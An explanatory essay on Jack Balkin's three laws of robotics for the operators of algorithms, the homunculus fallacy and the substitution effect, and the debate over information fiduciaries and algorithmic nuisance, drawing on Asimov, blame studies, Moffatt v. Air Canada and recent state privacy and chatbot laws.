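# Jack Balkin's three laws of robotics and the homunculus fallacy

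## Balkin's three laws and how they differ from Asimov's

Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale Law School, published an essay in 2017 called "The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data". The title refers to the three rules of conduct that science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories in 1942. Balkin's laws apply to the people and organisations that use robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence, rather than to the machines themselves. He thinks people who attribute intentions to a robot commit what he calls the homunculus fallacy, the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions is inside the robot or program. This account of the essay relies on its abstract and Balkin's other writings.

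### Asimov's laws and their failures

Asimov's three laws first appeared together in the short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless an order would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two. Because the laws are ranked, a robot must refuse an order to kill a person but obey an order to walk into a furnace.

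In the fiction, engineers build these rules into the robot's brain, and in most of the stories a robot cannot decide to ignore them. Asimov thought of them as safety features, like the hilts on knives, the banisters on stairs and the valves on pressure cookers. The legal scholars De Cooman and Petit (2023), who quote this comparison in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, call the approach regulation by design, meaning that the maker controls a risk through the way the product works.

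Most of the drama in Asimov's robot stories comes from robots following their laws or orders with results that nobody intended. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury need selenium for their life support and send a robot called Speedy to fetch some. Speedy is expensive, so his makers have strengthened the Third Law in him. The men forget this and give their order casually, which weakens the pull of the Second Law. As Speedy nears the selenium pool, the danger grows until the two pulls are equal. Though nothing in him has broken, he runs in circles around the pool while the men's oxygen runs low. In "Risk", engineers tell a robot test pilot to pull a control bar back firmly. The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the test. In "Little Lost Robot", scientists working near radiation find that their robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues, so they have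 the clause about inaction removed from the First Law in some robots. One scientist then loses his temper and tells a modified robot to get lost, and it hides among sixty-two robots that look just like it.

The case closest to Balkin's concern is in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*. Someone orders a robot to put poison in a glass for an experiment. A second robot, unaware of the poison, is then ordered to hand the glass to its master. Asimov later reworded the First Law to cover only harm the robot knows about. The change makes the law consistent but doesn't protect the victim, because the culprit is the person who split the murder between two robots, and instructions built into a robot don't bind that person.

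### What lawmakers did with them

Lawmakers have still borrowed Asimov's laws. De Cooman and Petit find this strange, since the stories describe failures. They give two examples, one from the European Parliament and one from France, that use Asimov in very different ways.

Delvaux (2016), a member of the European Parliament, wrote *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft report for the legal affairs committee dated 31 May. She wrote that Asimov's laws must be taken as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can turn the laws into machine code. This would hold until robots became self-aware, if they ever did. The Parliament's resolution the following February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), kept her sentence but dropped the condition about self-awareness. It also stated that the point holds for robots with built-in autonomy and the capacity to learn.

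Delvaux had applied the laws to people instead of machines about five months before Balkin's lecture, but for a different reason. She appealed to a technical obstacle, so her reason would no longer hold if engineers found a way to build such rules into machines. Balkin appeals to the power that some people hold over others through machines. His reason would still hold if robots were perfectly obedient, and might even be stronger, because the robots would be obeying somebody.

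The French text keeps the machine as the subject of the sentence. Raphan (2020), in *Charte de l'intelligence artificielle et des algorithmes*, a constitutional bill by a single member of the National Assembly, proposed adding a charter on AI to the preamble of the French constitution. One article restates Asimov's laws almost word for word, requiring that an AI system not harm a human being or a group of them, obey human orders and protect its own existence. Yet the article before it denies such a system legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in one's own name. The resulting obligations fall on the person or company that hosts or distributes the system, so even a drafter who copied Asimov directly had to make a human being or a company answer for the robot. De Cooman and Petit's surprise applies much better to this bill than to the Parliament's resolution, which had already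 abandoned the laws as a design for machines.

### The lecture and the change of addressee

Balkin first presented his essay on 27 October 2016 as a lecture at Ohio State University's law school. The event notice, Ohio State University's *The Sidley Austin Distinguished Lecture on Big Data Law and Policy* (2016), included two questions: whether a society run increasingly by algorithms needs ground rules and, if so, whether a government can set them without breaching the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech.

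A company that gathers and analyses data can argue that information is speech, and that a law restricting what it does with information is therefore censorship. Balkin (2018) responds in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* with two older legal ideas, the fiduciary and the nuisance, which in his view show where a government may regulate such companies without violating the US Constitution. His "laws of robotics" draw on both.

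Balkin had already focused on people's obligations rather than robots' in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). There he took the main question for lawyers to be how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and programs do good or cause injury. He expected people to be opportunistic about this, with owners claiming credit when a system produced something valuable and stressing its unpredictability when it broke something. He called this division the key question "at least at this early point in history", while robots were a long way from bearing responsibilities themselves. The 2017 abstract does not include that qualification.

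The abstract also describes the society in which these owners operate. Balkin calls it the algorithmic society, in which algorithms, robots and AI agents make many of the social and economic decisions. (An AI agent, in his writing, is a program that acts on someone's behalf.) Balkin argues that behind each of these technologies are governments and businesses that use it to govern large populations, and that they have more information, more ability to monitor and more computing power than the people they govern.

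Mortgage lending is an example. The lender may know an applicant's payment history and may buy more data and scores from other firms. It can also keep monitoring how borrowers behave and compare this applicant with many earlier ones. The applicant sees only a form and a decision. It would make little sense for her to attribute the decision to ill will in the scoring program. Someone chose the program, the data and the cut-off, and the law can regulate those choices.

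In the 2018 essay, Balkin distinguishes distributed power, which operates in many places, from democratic power, whose use many people help decide. His example of power that is distributed but not democratic is Apple's App Store, through which one company can control iPhones and iPads around the world.

### The legal ideas behind the laws

In the abstract, Balkin bases his laws on four ideas. Two of them, the homunculus fallacy and the substitution effect, describe problems. The substitution effect is his name for what happens to social power and relations when robots and programs stand in for people only for some purposes. The other two, the information fiduciary and algorithmic nuisance, supply the duties, and both adapt long-standing legal concepts.

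A fiduciary is someone who must act in good faith for another person because that person depends on them and cannot easily check their work. Doctors and lawyers are the standard examples. A patient tells a doctor things that could harm him if misused, and he usually lacks the training to judge whether the treatment is sound. The law therefore requires the doctor to look after the patient's interests, avoid conflicts of interest, and keep what she learns from being used against him. Balkin extends the idea to information fiduciaries, which are businesses that owe their users special duties of good faith because they hold their users' data and their users depend on them.

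Nuisance comes from property law. If a factory's smoke drifts over neighbouring gardens, nobody from the factory has trespassed, but the law lets the neighbours complain because they can no longer enjoy their land. A nuisance is private when it hurts a fairly small group in a distinctive way, and public when it affects a whole community, in which case the state must sue or regulate. Balkin stresses that an activity that may be tolerable in small amounts can become a nuisance simply because someone does too much of it.

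Economists describe the same smoke as an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on someone other than the person who chose it. The factory owner keeps the revenue while the neighbours cough and do extra washing, so the owner has no reason of his own to burn less. The term "algorithmic nuisance" applies this idea to the use of computational power to push the costs of one's own activity onto the public.

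*Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind, such as purpose or knowledge, that the law requires for some kinds of liability. Murder requires it, but a neighbour complaining of factory smoke does not have to show that the owner wished anyone ill. Balkin observed in 2015 that with robots and learning programs, it will usually be hard to show that any person behind the machine meant the harm or knew it was coming. A law that required proof of bad intent would miss most of the damage, and looking for the intent inside the program would repeat the homunculus fallacy. In the abstract, Balkin therefore calls socially unjustified pollution, rather than intentional discrimination, the best analogy for the harms of algorithmic decisions.

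### The three laws

With those terms in hand, the laws as Balkin states them in the abstract are short.

1. Those who operate robots, algorithms and AI agents are information fiduciaries. They owe their end-users, clients and customers "special duties of good faith and fair dealing".
2. Private businesses that are not information fiduciaries still owe duties to the general public.
3. The central public duty of anyone who uses these technologies is not to be an algorithmic nuisance. Businesses and organisations may not exploit their advantages in information, monitoring and computing power to make the public bear the costs of what they do.

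The second law establishes that a business without fiduciary duties still has duties to the public, but it does not specify them. The third law states the main one. It is also broader than the second, because it applies to organisations in general and to everyone who uses the technology, while the second mentions only private businesses.

Taken literally, the first law makes every operator a fiduciary, which would leave the second law with no one to apply to. Balkin's 2018 essay suggests how to read the two together. In it, he calls an enterprise an information fiduciary only if it has a relationship of trust with people. A social media company has such a relationship with the people who sign up for its service, but an employer that screens job applicants with an algorithm does not have one with the applicants. They are strangers to the employer, so the language of trust and betrayal does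 not fit. The second and third laws protect these strangers.

Balkin's laws therefore have a different structure from Asimov's. Asimov needed a ranking because a single robot has to follow all three rules at once, and Speedy shows what happens when two of them balance. The abstract doesn't rank Balkin's laws. Balkin sorts duties by the relation between whoever runs the technology and whoever it affects.

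The word "law" also means different things in the two sets. De Cooman and Petit explain this with the jurist Hans Kelsen's distinction between laws of nature, under which one event follows another, and legal rules, under which one event ought to follow another but may not. Asimov's laws belong with the laws of nature because they describe how a robot works. Balkin's are ordinary legal rules, which a company can understand and still break.

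Someone therefore has to be able to notice a breach and respond to it, a need that a robot's designer in Asimov's world could hope to avoid. In the paper's abstract, Balkin derives obligations of transparency, due process and accountability from his three laws rather than adding a fourth. Transparency may be part of what a fiduciary owes a client or a business owes the public. It may also be a precaution to stop firms from shifting harm onto other people, or to give those people a remedy once the harm is done.

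## How the homunculus fallacy and the substitution effect work

In 2020 Stanford's medical centre drew up a priority list for COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians got doses, though many were working on the front line, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) opens with this episode. People had decided to rank staff by formula and chosen what the formula would count, but both the leaders and the chanting doctors blamed the algorithm.

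The homunculus fallacy matters to Balkin's argument because this belief can shift blame away from the people who use a program. When a program causes harm, people may explain it in the way most familiar to them, as they would explain another person's behaviour, and suppose that the program wanted the result or didn't care about it. They then blame the program. Because it has no money or job to lose, the complaint goes no further, and nobody questions the people who bought the program, set its targets and put it to work.

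### Where the blame goes

Psychologists have tested parts of this chain. In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. The AI's average share was about 8 per cent, but people who saw more of a mind in it gave it more. In a second study, Joo described the AI to some participants as a tall thirty-year-old man with hobbies, and told the others only what it did. The humanlike description raised blame for the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale but did not lower blame for the company.

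Participants blamed the company less only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100. In the third study, which had this rule, describing the AI as humanlike raised its share from about 6 to 10 per cent and lowered the company's from about 29 to 23 per cent. The drop was barely statistically significant, and the company still received more than twice as much blame as the AI. So there is fair evidence that people blame a machine more when they see a mind in it, but much weaker evidence that they then blame the company less.

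Juries, however, often have to make the shares of fault add up to 100 per cent. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again, this time among the victim, the user and the deployer (the company that runs the system).

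In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI could no longer share the blame, one juror moved all 15 of its points to the deployer. Another divided them among the remaining parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, and cut the deployer's to 30.

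In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Much of that was proportional spreading, but after allowing for it, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 27 per cent. A victim who has lost $100,000 normally collects $75,000 if they bear 25 per cent of the fault, compared with $90,000 if they bear 10 per cent. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault collects nothing. Blaming a machine may therefore shift blame to the injured person, which is worse than nobody being blamed.

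It is less clear that jurors blame an AI because they imagine someone inside it. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relation between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in AI systems. They asked about the systems people use in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the one in the story, so both results can be right. Other work also suggests that people can blame a machine without mistaking it for a person. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared warning systems in cars and found that people split responsibility between the driver and the system when it ran on AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both systems as tools. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the other chose to hack banks. Participants put more blame on the hacker, whether that was the human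 or the AI, so perhaps people simply blame whichever party carried out the act.

### The older fallacy in the philosophy of mind

The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the name "homunculus fallacy" decades before Balkin. Wittgenstein had remarked that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind, be conscious or unconscious. Kenny complained that psychologists, physiologists and computer experts ignored this when they applied such words to brains and electrical systems. They defended this as a harmless teaching device, but he thought it caused confusion. The crudest form of the fallacy explains how a man sees by supposing that a little man in his head looks at pictures, which leaves the little man's sight unexplained.

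Kenny and Balkin both object to using human words for things that are too unlike humans, but for different reasons. In Kenny's example, talking this way leads a physiologist to a bad theory of vision. Balkin worries about who escapes responsibility as a result, a problem that could arise even if nobody had a theory of the machine.

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor denies that the philosophers' version is a fallacy. She objects to a rule in cognitive science that philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and William Lycan defend. Under this rule, an explanation of a mental ability must break it down into simpler and stupider abilities, until the smallest parts need no intelligence. Attributing the whole's ability to one of its parts supposedly explains nothing. Figdor replies that scientists routinely do this without trouble. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules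 vibrate, and both planets and atomic nuclei rotate. Nobody finds the rotation mysterious, because equations define it regardless of what is rotating.

She thinks that psychology is acquiring equations of the same kind. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, a person choosing between two answers gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The model captures how people lose accuracy when they hurry. Researchers built it on human data and later applied it to fruit flies, but they couldn't know whether it would fit without testing it.

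If Figdor is right, nobody can rule out in advance that a program decides or predicts things in the sense that people do. She doesn't grant these abilities to every program, since in her view nothing intrinsic to an artificial neural network settles whether it represents a psychological process. Having good or bad intentions, as Balkin's little person does, also takes much more than the ability to choose between two answers. Still, her argument gives a reason to question the word "false" in his definition, because some future system might pass the relevant tests, and then it would not be a fallacy to believe that it had intentions.

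Balkin's legal conclusion would hold even if machines had minds. A shop is generally liable for what its assistants do on the job, although they have minds and intentions of their own. The case for placing duties on whoever uses a machine requires only that somebody chose to use it. The homunculus fallacy helps explain why people overlook that choice.

### Balkin's reply to Calo

Balkin's second idea, the substitution effect, comes from his 2015 essay replying to Ryan Calo, who taught law at the University of Washington. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo argued that the features distinguishing a new technology from earlier ones, which he called its essential qualities, drive the legal disputes about it. He named three for robots. Embodiment lets software do physical harm, emergence means that robots do useful or harmful things in ways nobody can anticipate, and social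 valence is people's tendency to react to a robot as if it were a person.

Calo's evidence for social valence included a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. In research at Stanford, people working through a robot shared more of the blame for failure and praise for success with it the more humanlike it was. Calo thought this would unsettle the law, which tends to sort the world into people and tools. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window, courts blame the owner, but if a man jumps out, they ask whether he was doing his job. A robot fits neither pattern well, and Calo expected the law to need a new category of legal subject, "halfway between person and object".

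Balkin liked that phrase but rejected the idea of essential qualities. He wrote that thirty years earlier, people might have said the essential thing about a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 that was not its main use. He also thought that some of Calo's essential qualities came partly from the law. Physical injury by robots stands out to lawyers because judges had already limited liability for the purely economic losses that software causes. A lawyer who starts from the nature of the machine can miss this effect of the law, and can also miss that people are using the machine on one another.

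Balkin had a different objection to social valence. He argued that people usually don't confuse robots with living things. They know what a robot is but still let it stand in for a person or an animal in certain contexts and for certain purposes, which he called the substitution effect. The abstract of his later essay is slightly at odds with this. There he warns of a false belief that someone is inside the machine, but by his earlier account most people hold no such belief. The warning-system experiment fits the earlier account better, since its participants called the system a tool and still held it responsible.

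### What a substitute is for

Some substitution is emotional and hardly deliberate. A patient blames a surgical robot for a botched operation. A family feels betrayed when its companion robot sends personal data to a corporation. Balkin points out that nobody would think a camera and a microphone could betray them. The robot did no more than those devices would do, but the family had treated it as a companion.

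Other substitutions are deliberate. A government may prefer robot soldiers because they have no families and don't come home in body bags, so it loses less support over a destructive war. A company may prefer robots to workers because robots won't join a union. Balkin compares such choices to buying margarine, which is supposed to give the pleasure of butter without the calories. Lawmakers might also deliberately treat a robot as having a guilty mind, as a legal fiction, so that existing rules on accomplices and employers apply to its owner, operator or designer. Balkin doesn't object to this, presumably because the people who adopt a fiction know it is one and use it to hold a human being responsible.

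Both kinds are partial. A substitute teacher takes over a lesson but probably doesn't get the regular teacher's pension or the pupils' full respect. Robots likewise take over single human capacities, such as fighting, nursing or consoling, without the rest. Balkin calls them "special-purpose human beings". People often want robots because of what they lack. A robot nurse doesn't tire, and a robot soldier doesn't suffer from post-traumatic stress. But some of what is missing also restrains the people in charge, because a government that sends human soldiers has to answer to their families.

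People treat a substitute as equivalent to the real thing while that suits them, but Balkin says they often reserve the right to stop. An owner can therefore describe a machine to customers as a trusted adviser and to a court as a piece of software, or the reverse.

### Credit, blame and an airline's chatbot

This is why Balkin expected owners to use a system's unpredictability as an excuse when it did harm, and to play it down when the system produced something they could own. Dong and Bocian (2023) found a similar pattern in ordinary moral judgement. Across the three studies in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, with 1,259 participants, people held an AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. The excuse may also affect behaviour before any harm is done. People avoid profitable dishonesty partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and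 *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* proposes that handing the task to a machine reduces this discomfort.

The best-known legal example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew, and applied in time. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

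According to the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member called this argument remarkable and paraphrased it as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Commentators often report that Air Canada blamed the chatbot as if it were a person, which the decision doesn't quite support. The law firm McMillan, for instance, wrote in *A Word of Caution* that the airline itself had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

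So *Moffatt* is poor evidence that the airline believed in a little person inside its chatbot, and a better example of substitution. Air Canada used the chatbot to answer customers' questions, and in its defence it listed the chatbot alongside its human representatives. That comparison should not have helped, because companies are commonly responsible for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal didn't need the comparison, because it held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, which would have left the loss with the victim, as some of the mock jurors did. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

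The ruling is weak support for a general rule. Within a week of its release, Daly, Allan and Low (2024) discussed it in an email exchange headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Low thought the point about the chatbot must be correct. Daly noted that an employee, possibly without legal training, had represented the airline. Allan wondered whether the airline's argument came from defamation law, where courts, most obviously in England, have held that Google is not responsible for search results produced without human intervention. Balkin had raised the other half of that issue in 2015, when he asked whether a search company's rankings should count as its own speech and so receive constitutional protection. A company that won on both points could claim its rankings as its own speech to resist government regulation, yet deny responsibility for them when they injured somebody.

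### From substitution to risk

Many people harmed by an algorithm lack the screenshot and the single company to sue that Moffatt had, which is one reason lawmakers have moved away from framing the problem as a substitution effect. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) observes that early discussion of AI law, for which she cites Balkin's essay, focused on what should happen when a machine replaces a driver, a doctor or a judge. Regulators then turned to risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across a population in advance, usually under an expert agency, instead of compensating individuals afterwards. Her examples include the European Union's AI Act, still a draft at the time, and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. Both rely on developers to assess and reduce the risks of their own systems.

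Kaminski explains the turn partly by comparing algorithmic harm to environmental harm. Both are often spread over many people and hard to measure or trace to a cause, and individual victims may have too little at stake to sue. Balkin's abstract also compares algorithmic harm to pollution, so his thinking had moved in this direction before most regulators' had.

She thinks this change has drawbacks. Under risk regulation, officials usually assume that the technology will go ahead and needs only adjustment, and their methods are poorly suited to unquantifiable harms to dignity or autonomy. She wants regulators to combine risk regulation with liability and with more precautionary rules. When a program helps to sentence offenders, thinking about substitution raises the more basic question of whether a machine should stand in for a judge at all, while an official who begins with an impact assessment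 is more likely to ask how to make the program's sentences more accurate.

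## What the three laws require, and the objections to them

### What an information fiduciary owes

Balkin pointed out in 2018 that a family talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is talking to a corporation, because the device sends what it hears to Amazon's servers. He compared Alexa to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who sees every foolish thing his employer does and must keep it to himself. In Balkin's view, Amazon should owe the family the same discretion.

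Balkin would place this duty on internet providers, search engines and social media companies too, but he wants it to be lighter than a doctor's. Many online services make their money from what they know about their users, which doctors don't do with patients. Search engine and social media companies also want people to say as much as possible in public, even if they regret it later. And people don't expect an internet provider to warn them about their diet, as they would a doctor. The companies' central duty would still be not to act like con artists, who win people's trust to get their information and then use it against them.

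Under this test, a company that recorded a family's quarrels and sold them to a divorce lawyer would clearly be in breach. It might not be if it used the same recordings to advertise garden furniture to the family, since Balkin accepts that online services make money from data. It is much harder to judge a company that works out when a user is lonely and shows her more videos at those times. Tal Zarsky, who reviewed Balkin's essay for the online journal Jotwell in 2018, predicted that the con-artist rule would be hard to put into legal language.

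### Khan and Pozen's critique

Lina Khan and David Pozen, then both at Columbia Law School, wrote an influential attack on the idea, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example was Facebook, which earns its money from advertisers. Its directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen could not see how users' interests would come first unless the law dismantled advertising based on people's behaviour, which Balkin had ruled out.

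They also thought Facebook was not much like a doctor. A doctor has to know a patient's symptoms to treat her, but Facebook can connect people with their friends without tracking them across the internet. It has chosen to make that tracking a condition of using its service. Patients also understand and approve the basic terms of their treatment, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

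Khan and Pozen also worried that a fiduciary law would make lawmakers complacent about Facebook's business model and market dominance, which they blamed for many of the harms. Pozen noted in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had sounded supportive of the proposal.

The objection about shareholders is the weakest. Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that directors must keep their company within the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, corporate law would require the directors to comply. The bank Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers, although their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. A company's strong incentive to exploit its customers doesn't count against fiduciary duties either, since that incentive is often why the law imposes them. Tuch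 conceded that strict duties might force digital companies to make major changes and lose some income, but he thought this might give Khan and Pozen a reason to support such duties.

Balkin gave his own answer in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). Its abstract, reproduced in barnoldlaw's legal blog post *Fiduciaries* (2020), divides the fiduciary's obligations into confidentiality, care and loyalty, and says that they must "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data takes them on too. Like Tuch, Balkin finds these obligations consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. He expects them to transform existing business models, which sounds bolder than the position Khan and Pozen had attributed to him. He agrees that they can't replace competition law, but argues that competition law can't replace them either, because ten small companies can spy on their users just as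 one large one can, and that it might even make privacy worse.

Tuch and Balkin together answer the objection about shareholders. Balkin also has a fair reply on market power, since a government can both impose fiduciary duties on Facebook and break it up. His answer to the objection about consent is weaker. People who don't know what a company does with their data haven't entrusted it with anything in the way a patient entrusts a doctor. Balkin could reply that their ignorance is why they need protection, because he bases the duty on dependence and vulnerability. But then the comparison with doctors gives lawmakers little guidance on what loyalty forbids.

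The two sides also disagree about the First Amendment. Balkin originally argued that the government may regulate information passing between a fiduciary and a client because it isn't part of public debate. Khan and Pozen thought that the Supreme Court's recent free-speech decisions made this advantage "probably chimerical". In the 2020 abstract, Balkin proposes another basis for regulation. American law protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post, and he regards much of this immunity as a subsidy that the Constitution doesn't require. In return for it, the government could demand that platforms accept fiduciary duties, let other companies' applications work with theirs, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms. This gives the government some leverage over Facebook, but probably very little over mortgage lenders or makers of smart toasters, which need the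 immunity less.

### What legislatures have done

In *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties*, published by the LPE Project as part of a symposium on Khan and Pozen's article, Harold Feld noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary. He thought the idea would be more useful as a model for privacy statutes, and legislators have tried to use it that way.

In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic US senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. Senator Brian Schatz introduced the latest version on 18 December 2025, according to *Data Care Act of 2025* on the unofficial tracker congress.wiki. It would forbid companies to use data in ways that seriously harm users or would shock a reasonable person, according to Modern Action's tracker page of the same title. In September 2026 the bill was still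 with the Senate Commerce Committee.

The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Duty of Data Loyalty Act* (2026), a bill, went further in defining betrayal. It would have made a company disloyal if its use of data, or the design of its technology, benefited it out of proportion to the risk for users. The bill's narrower rules would have banned advertising that relies on tracking people across different companies' websites, but allowed a company to advertise on its own site to people whose data it had collected itself. This answers Khan and Pozen more exactly than Balkin does, because it identifies which part of Facebook's business would have to end.

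Vermont enacted a different bill, the Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act, which the governor signed on 16 June 2026 and which takes effect in 2028. It most closely resembles Connecticut's privacy law, according to Inside Privacy's *Vermont Data Privacy Bill Signed into Law* (2026). The privacy group EPIC had urged legislators to reject it in the hope of something stronger, according to the group's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). As of late 2026, no American legislature appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty to users. Khan and Pozen feared that fiduciary laws would crowd out more ambitious ones, but Vermont passed a conventional privacy law instead of the more ambitious loyalty bill.

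States have moved faster on chatbots that people use for company, which closely resemble Balkin's personal robots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that California's law of October 2025 requires operators to make disclosures and reduce risks, especially to minors, and lets injured people sue. About a dozen states had such laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). These laws regulate the operator rather than the robot, as Balkin wanted. But requiring an operator to remind a lonely user that she is talking to software does not stop the company from exploiting what she tells the chatbot.

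### Why Balkin compares the harm to pollution

A duty to users does little for people who were never users. Vermont's loyalty bill, for instance, left out the data that employers collect from job applicants for hiring. Balkin's third law, against algorithmic nuisance, is meant to protect non-users such as these applicants.

Balkin thinks the ordinary law of negligence can deal with algorithms that are badly designed or use skewed data. He is more interested in algorithms that make sense for the company using them. An employer with twenty vacancies loses little by turning away good candidates, as long as the twenty people it hires are good. It may therefore reasonably choose a program that wrongly rejects many people and wrongly accepts very few. Nobody at the firm has to dislike the people it rejects, so a court looking for intentional discrimination would find none. American employment law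 also covers some unintentional discrimination, but only against groups it protects, such as people of a particular race or sex. It usually doesn't help an applicant whom a program marks down for, say, an odd pattern of past addresses.

The harm also builds up. Companies buy scores and reuse them for new purposes, so one lender's judgment of a person may later count against her when she looks for a job or a flat. Balkin compares this to adding a little pollutant to a shared river. Each company may be careful and add only a little harm, but algorithms make judgments so cheap that companies make far more of them. He also fears that people will arrange their lives to suit the programs that score them. He proposes making companies bear the costs they impose on others.

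An invented example shows how this would change a firm's behaviour. A screening tool saves a firm $50 on each of its 10,000 applicants, but it rejects 300 suitable people, who lose $2,000 each. For $100,000, the firm could have staff review the tool's decisions, which would cut the wrongful rejections to 100.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the tool | $500,000 | $500,000 |
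| Cost of review | $0 | $100,000 |
| Applicants' losses | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's gain if applicants bear the losses | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Firm's gain if it bears the losses itself | −$100,000 | $200,000 |

If the applicants bear the losses, the firm makes $100,000 more by skipping the review. If the firm bears them, it loses money without the review and makes $200,000 with it, so it pays for the review. The review is also worthwhile for everyone taken together, because it costs $100,000 and prevents $400,000 of losses.

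### How well the analogy fits

These figures would be hard to find in practice. An inspector can measure smoke at the chimney, but an employer doesn't learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job. To count the wrongful rejections, it might have to hire some rejected applicants at random and see how they perform. The loss per person is just as uncertain. Someone who finds an equally good job the following week loses very little, but someone rejected by twenty employers because of the same score may lose a career, and it is hard to say how much of that loss any one employer caused.

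The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose that before the firm bought the tool, its staff also wrongly rejected 300 people. If the law charges the firm only for errors above the old level, the firm owes nothing and skips the review, even though the review would still prevent $400,000 of losses. If the law charges it for every error, the firm does the review, but it must also pay for mistakes that employers have always made at other people's expense. Comparing the harm to pollution doesn't settle which rule is fairer.

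Wrongful rejections also differ from smoke because, if the firm has a fixed number of vacancies, somebody else gets the job each time. The 300 applicants still lose $600,000, but society as a whole loses less because other people gain. The analogy is strongest when companies share scores, since the same people may then lose every time.

Actual nuisance law would probably not help the 300. Goldberg (2024) argues in *On Being a Nuisance* that private and public nuisance share a common core, wrongful interference with other people's use of physical spaces or resources. A rejected job application doesn't fit this description the way smoke in a garden does. A private person who sues over a public nuisance must also show a "special injury", a harm different in kind from the one the general public suffers.

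American cities, states and tribes have nevertheless brought public nuisance claims over guns, opioids and the effects of internet platforms on mental health. Goldberg reports that the states' highest courts have tended to be sceptical, but that some lower courts have been more receptive and that their receptiveness helped produce settlements worth billions of dollars. Some scholars want a broader law, under which anyone who creates a risk to the public has a duty to reduce it. That would fit Balkin's proposal much better than Goldberg's version does. For now, algorithmic nuisance is better understood as advice to legislators than as a claim that a rejected applicant could bring in court.

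Goldberg and Balkin also disagree about what makes a nuisance wrong. Under Balkin's economic approach, a firm that pays for its errors has remedied them. Goldberg sees a nuisance as a breach of what neighbours or citizens owe one another, so a firm that kept wrongly rejecting people might still be wronging them even if it compensated them.

### Transparency, due process and a fourth law

Due process follows from the duty not to be a nuisance. A rejected applicant in the example cannot know that she is one of the 300. She is unlikely to claim her $2,000 unless the firm has to tell her that a program rejected her, give its reasons and let her contest them. If nobody claims, the firm has no reason to pay for the review.

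Individual complaints aren't enough, however, because no single applicant can see how often the tool makes mistakes. A regulator needs the firm's records to find that out. An information fiduciary also owes its users openness, but explaining an algorithm to each of them may achieve little. Balkin's 2020 proposal has regulators inspect the algorithm instead.

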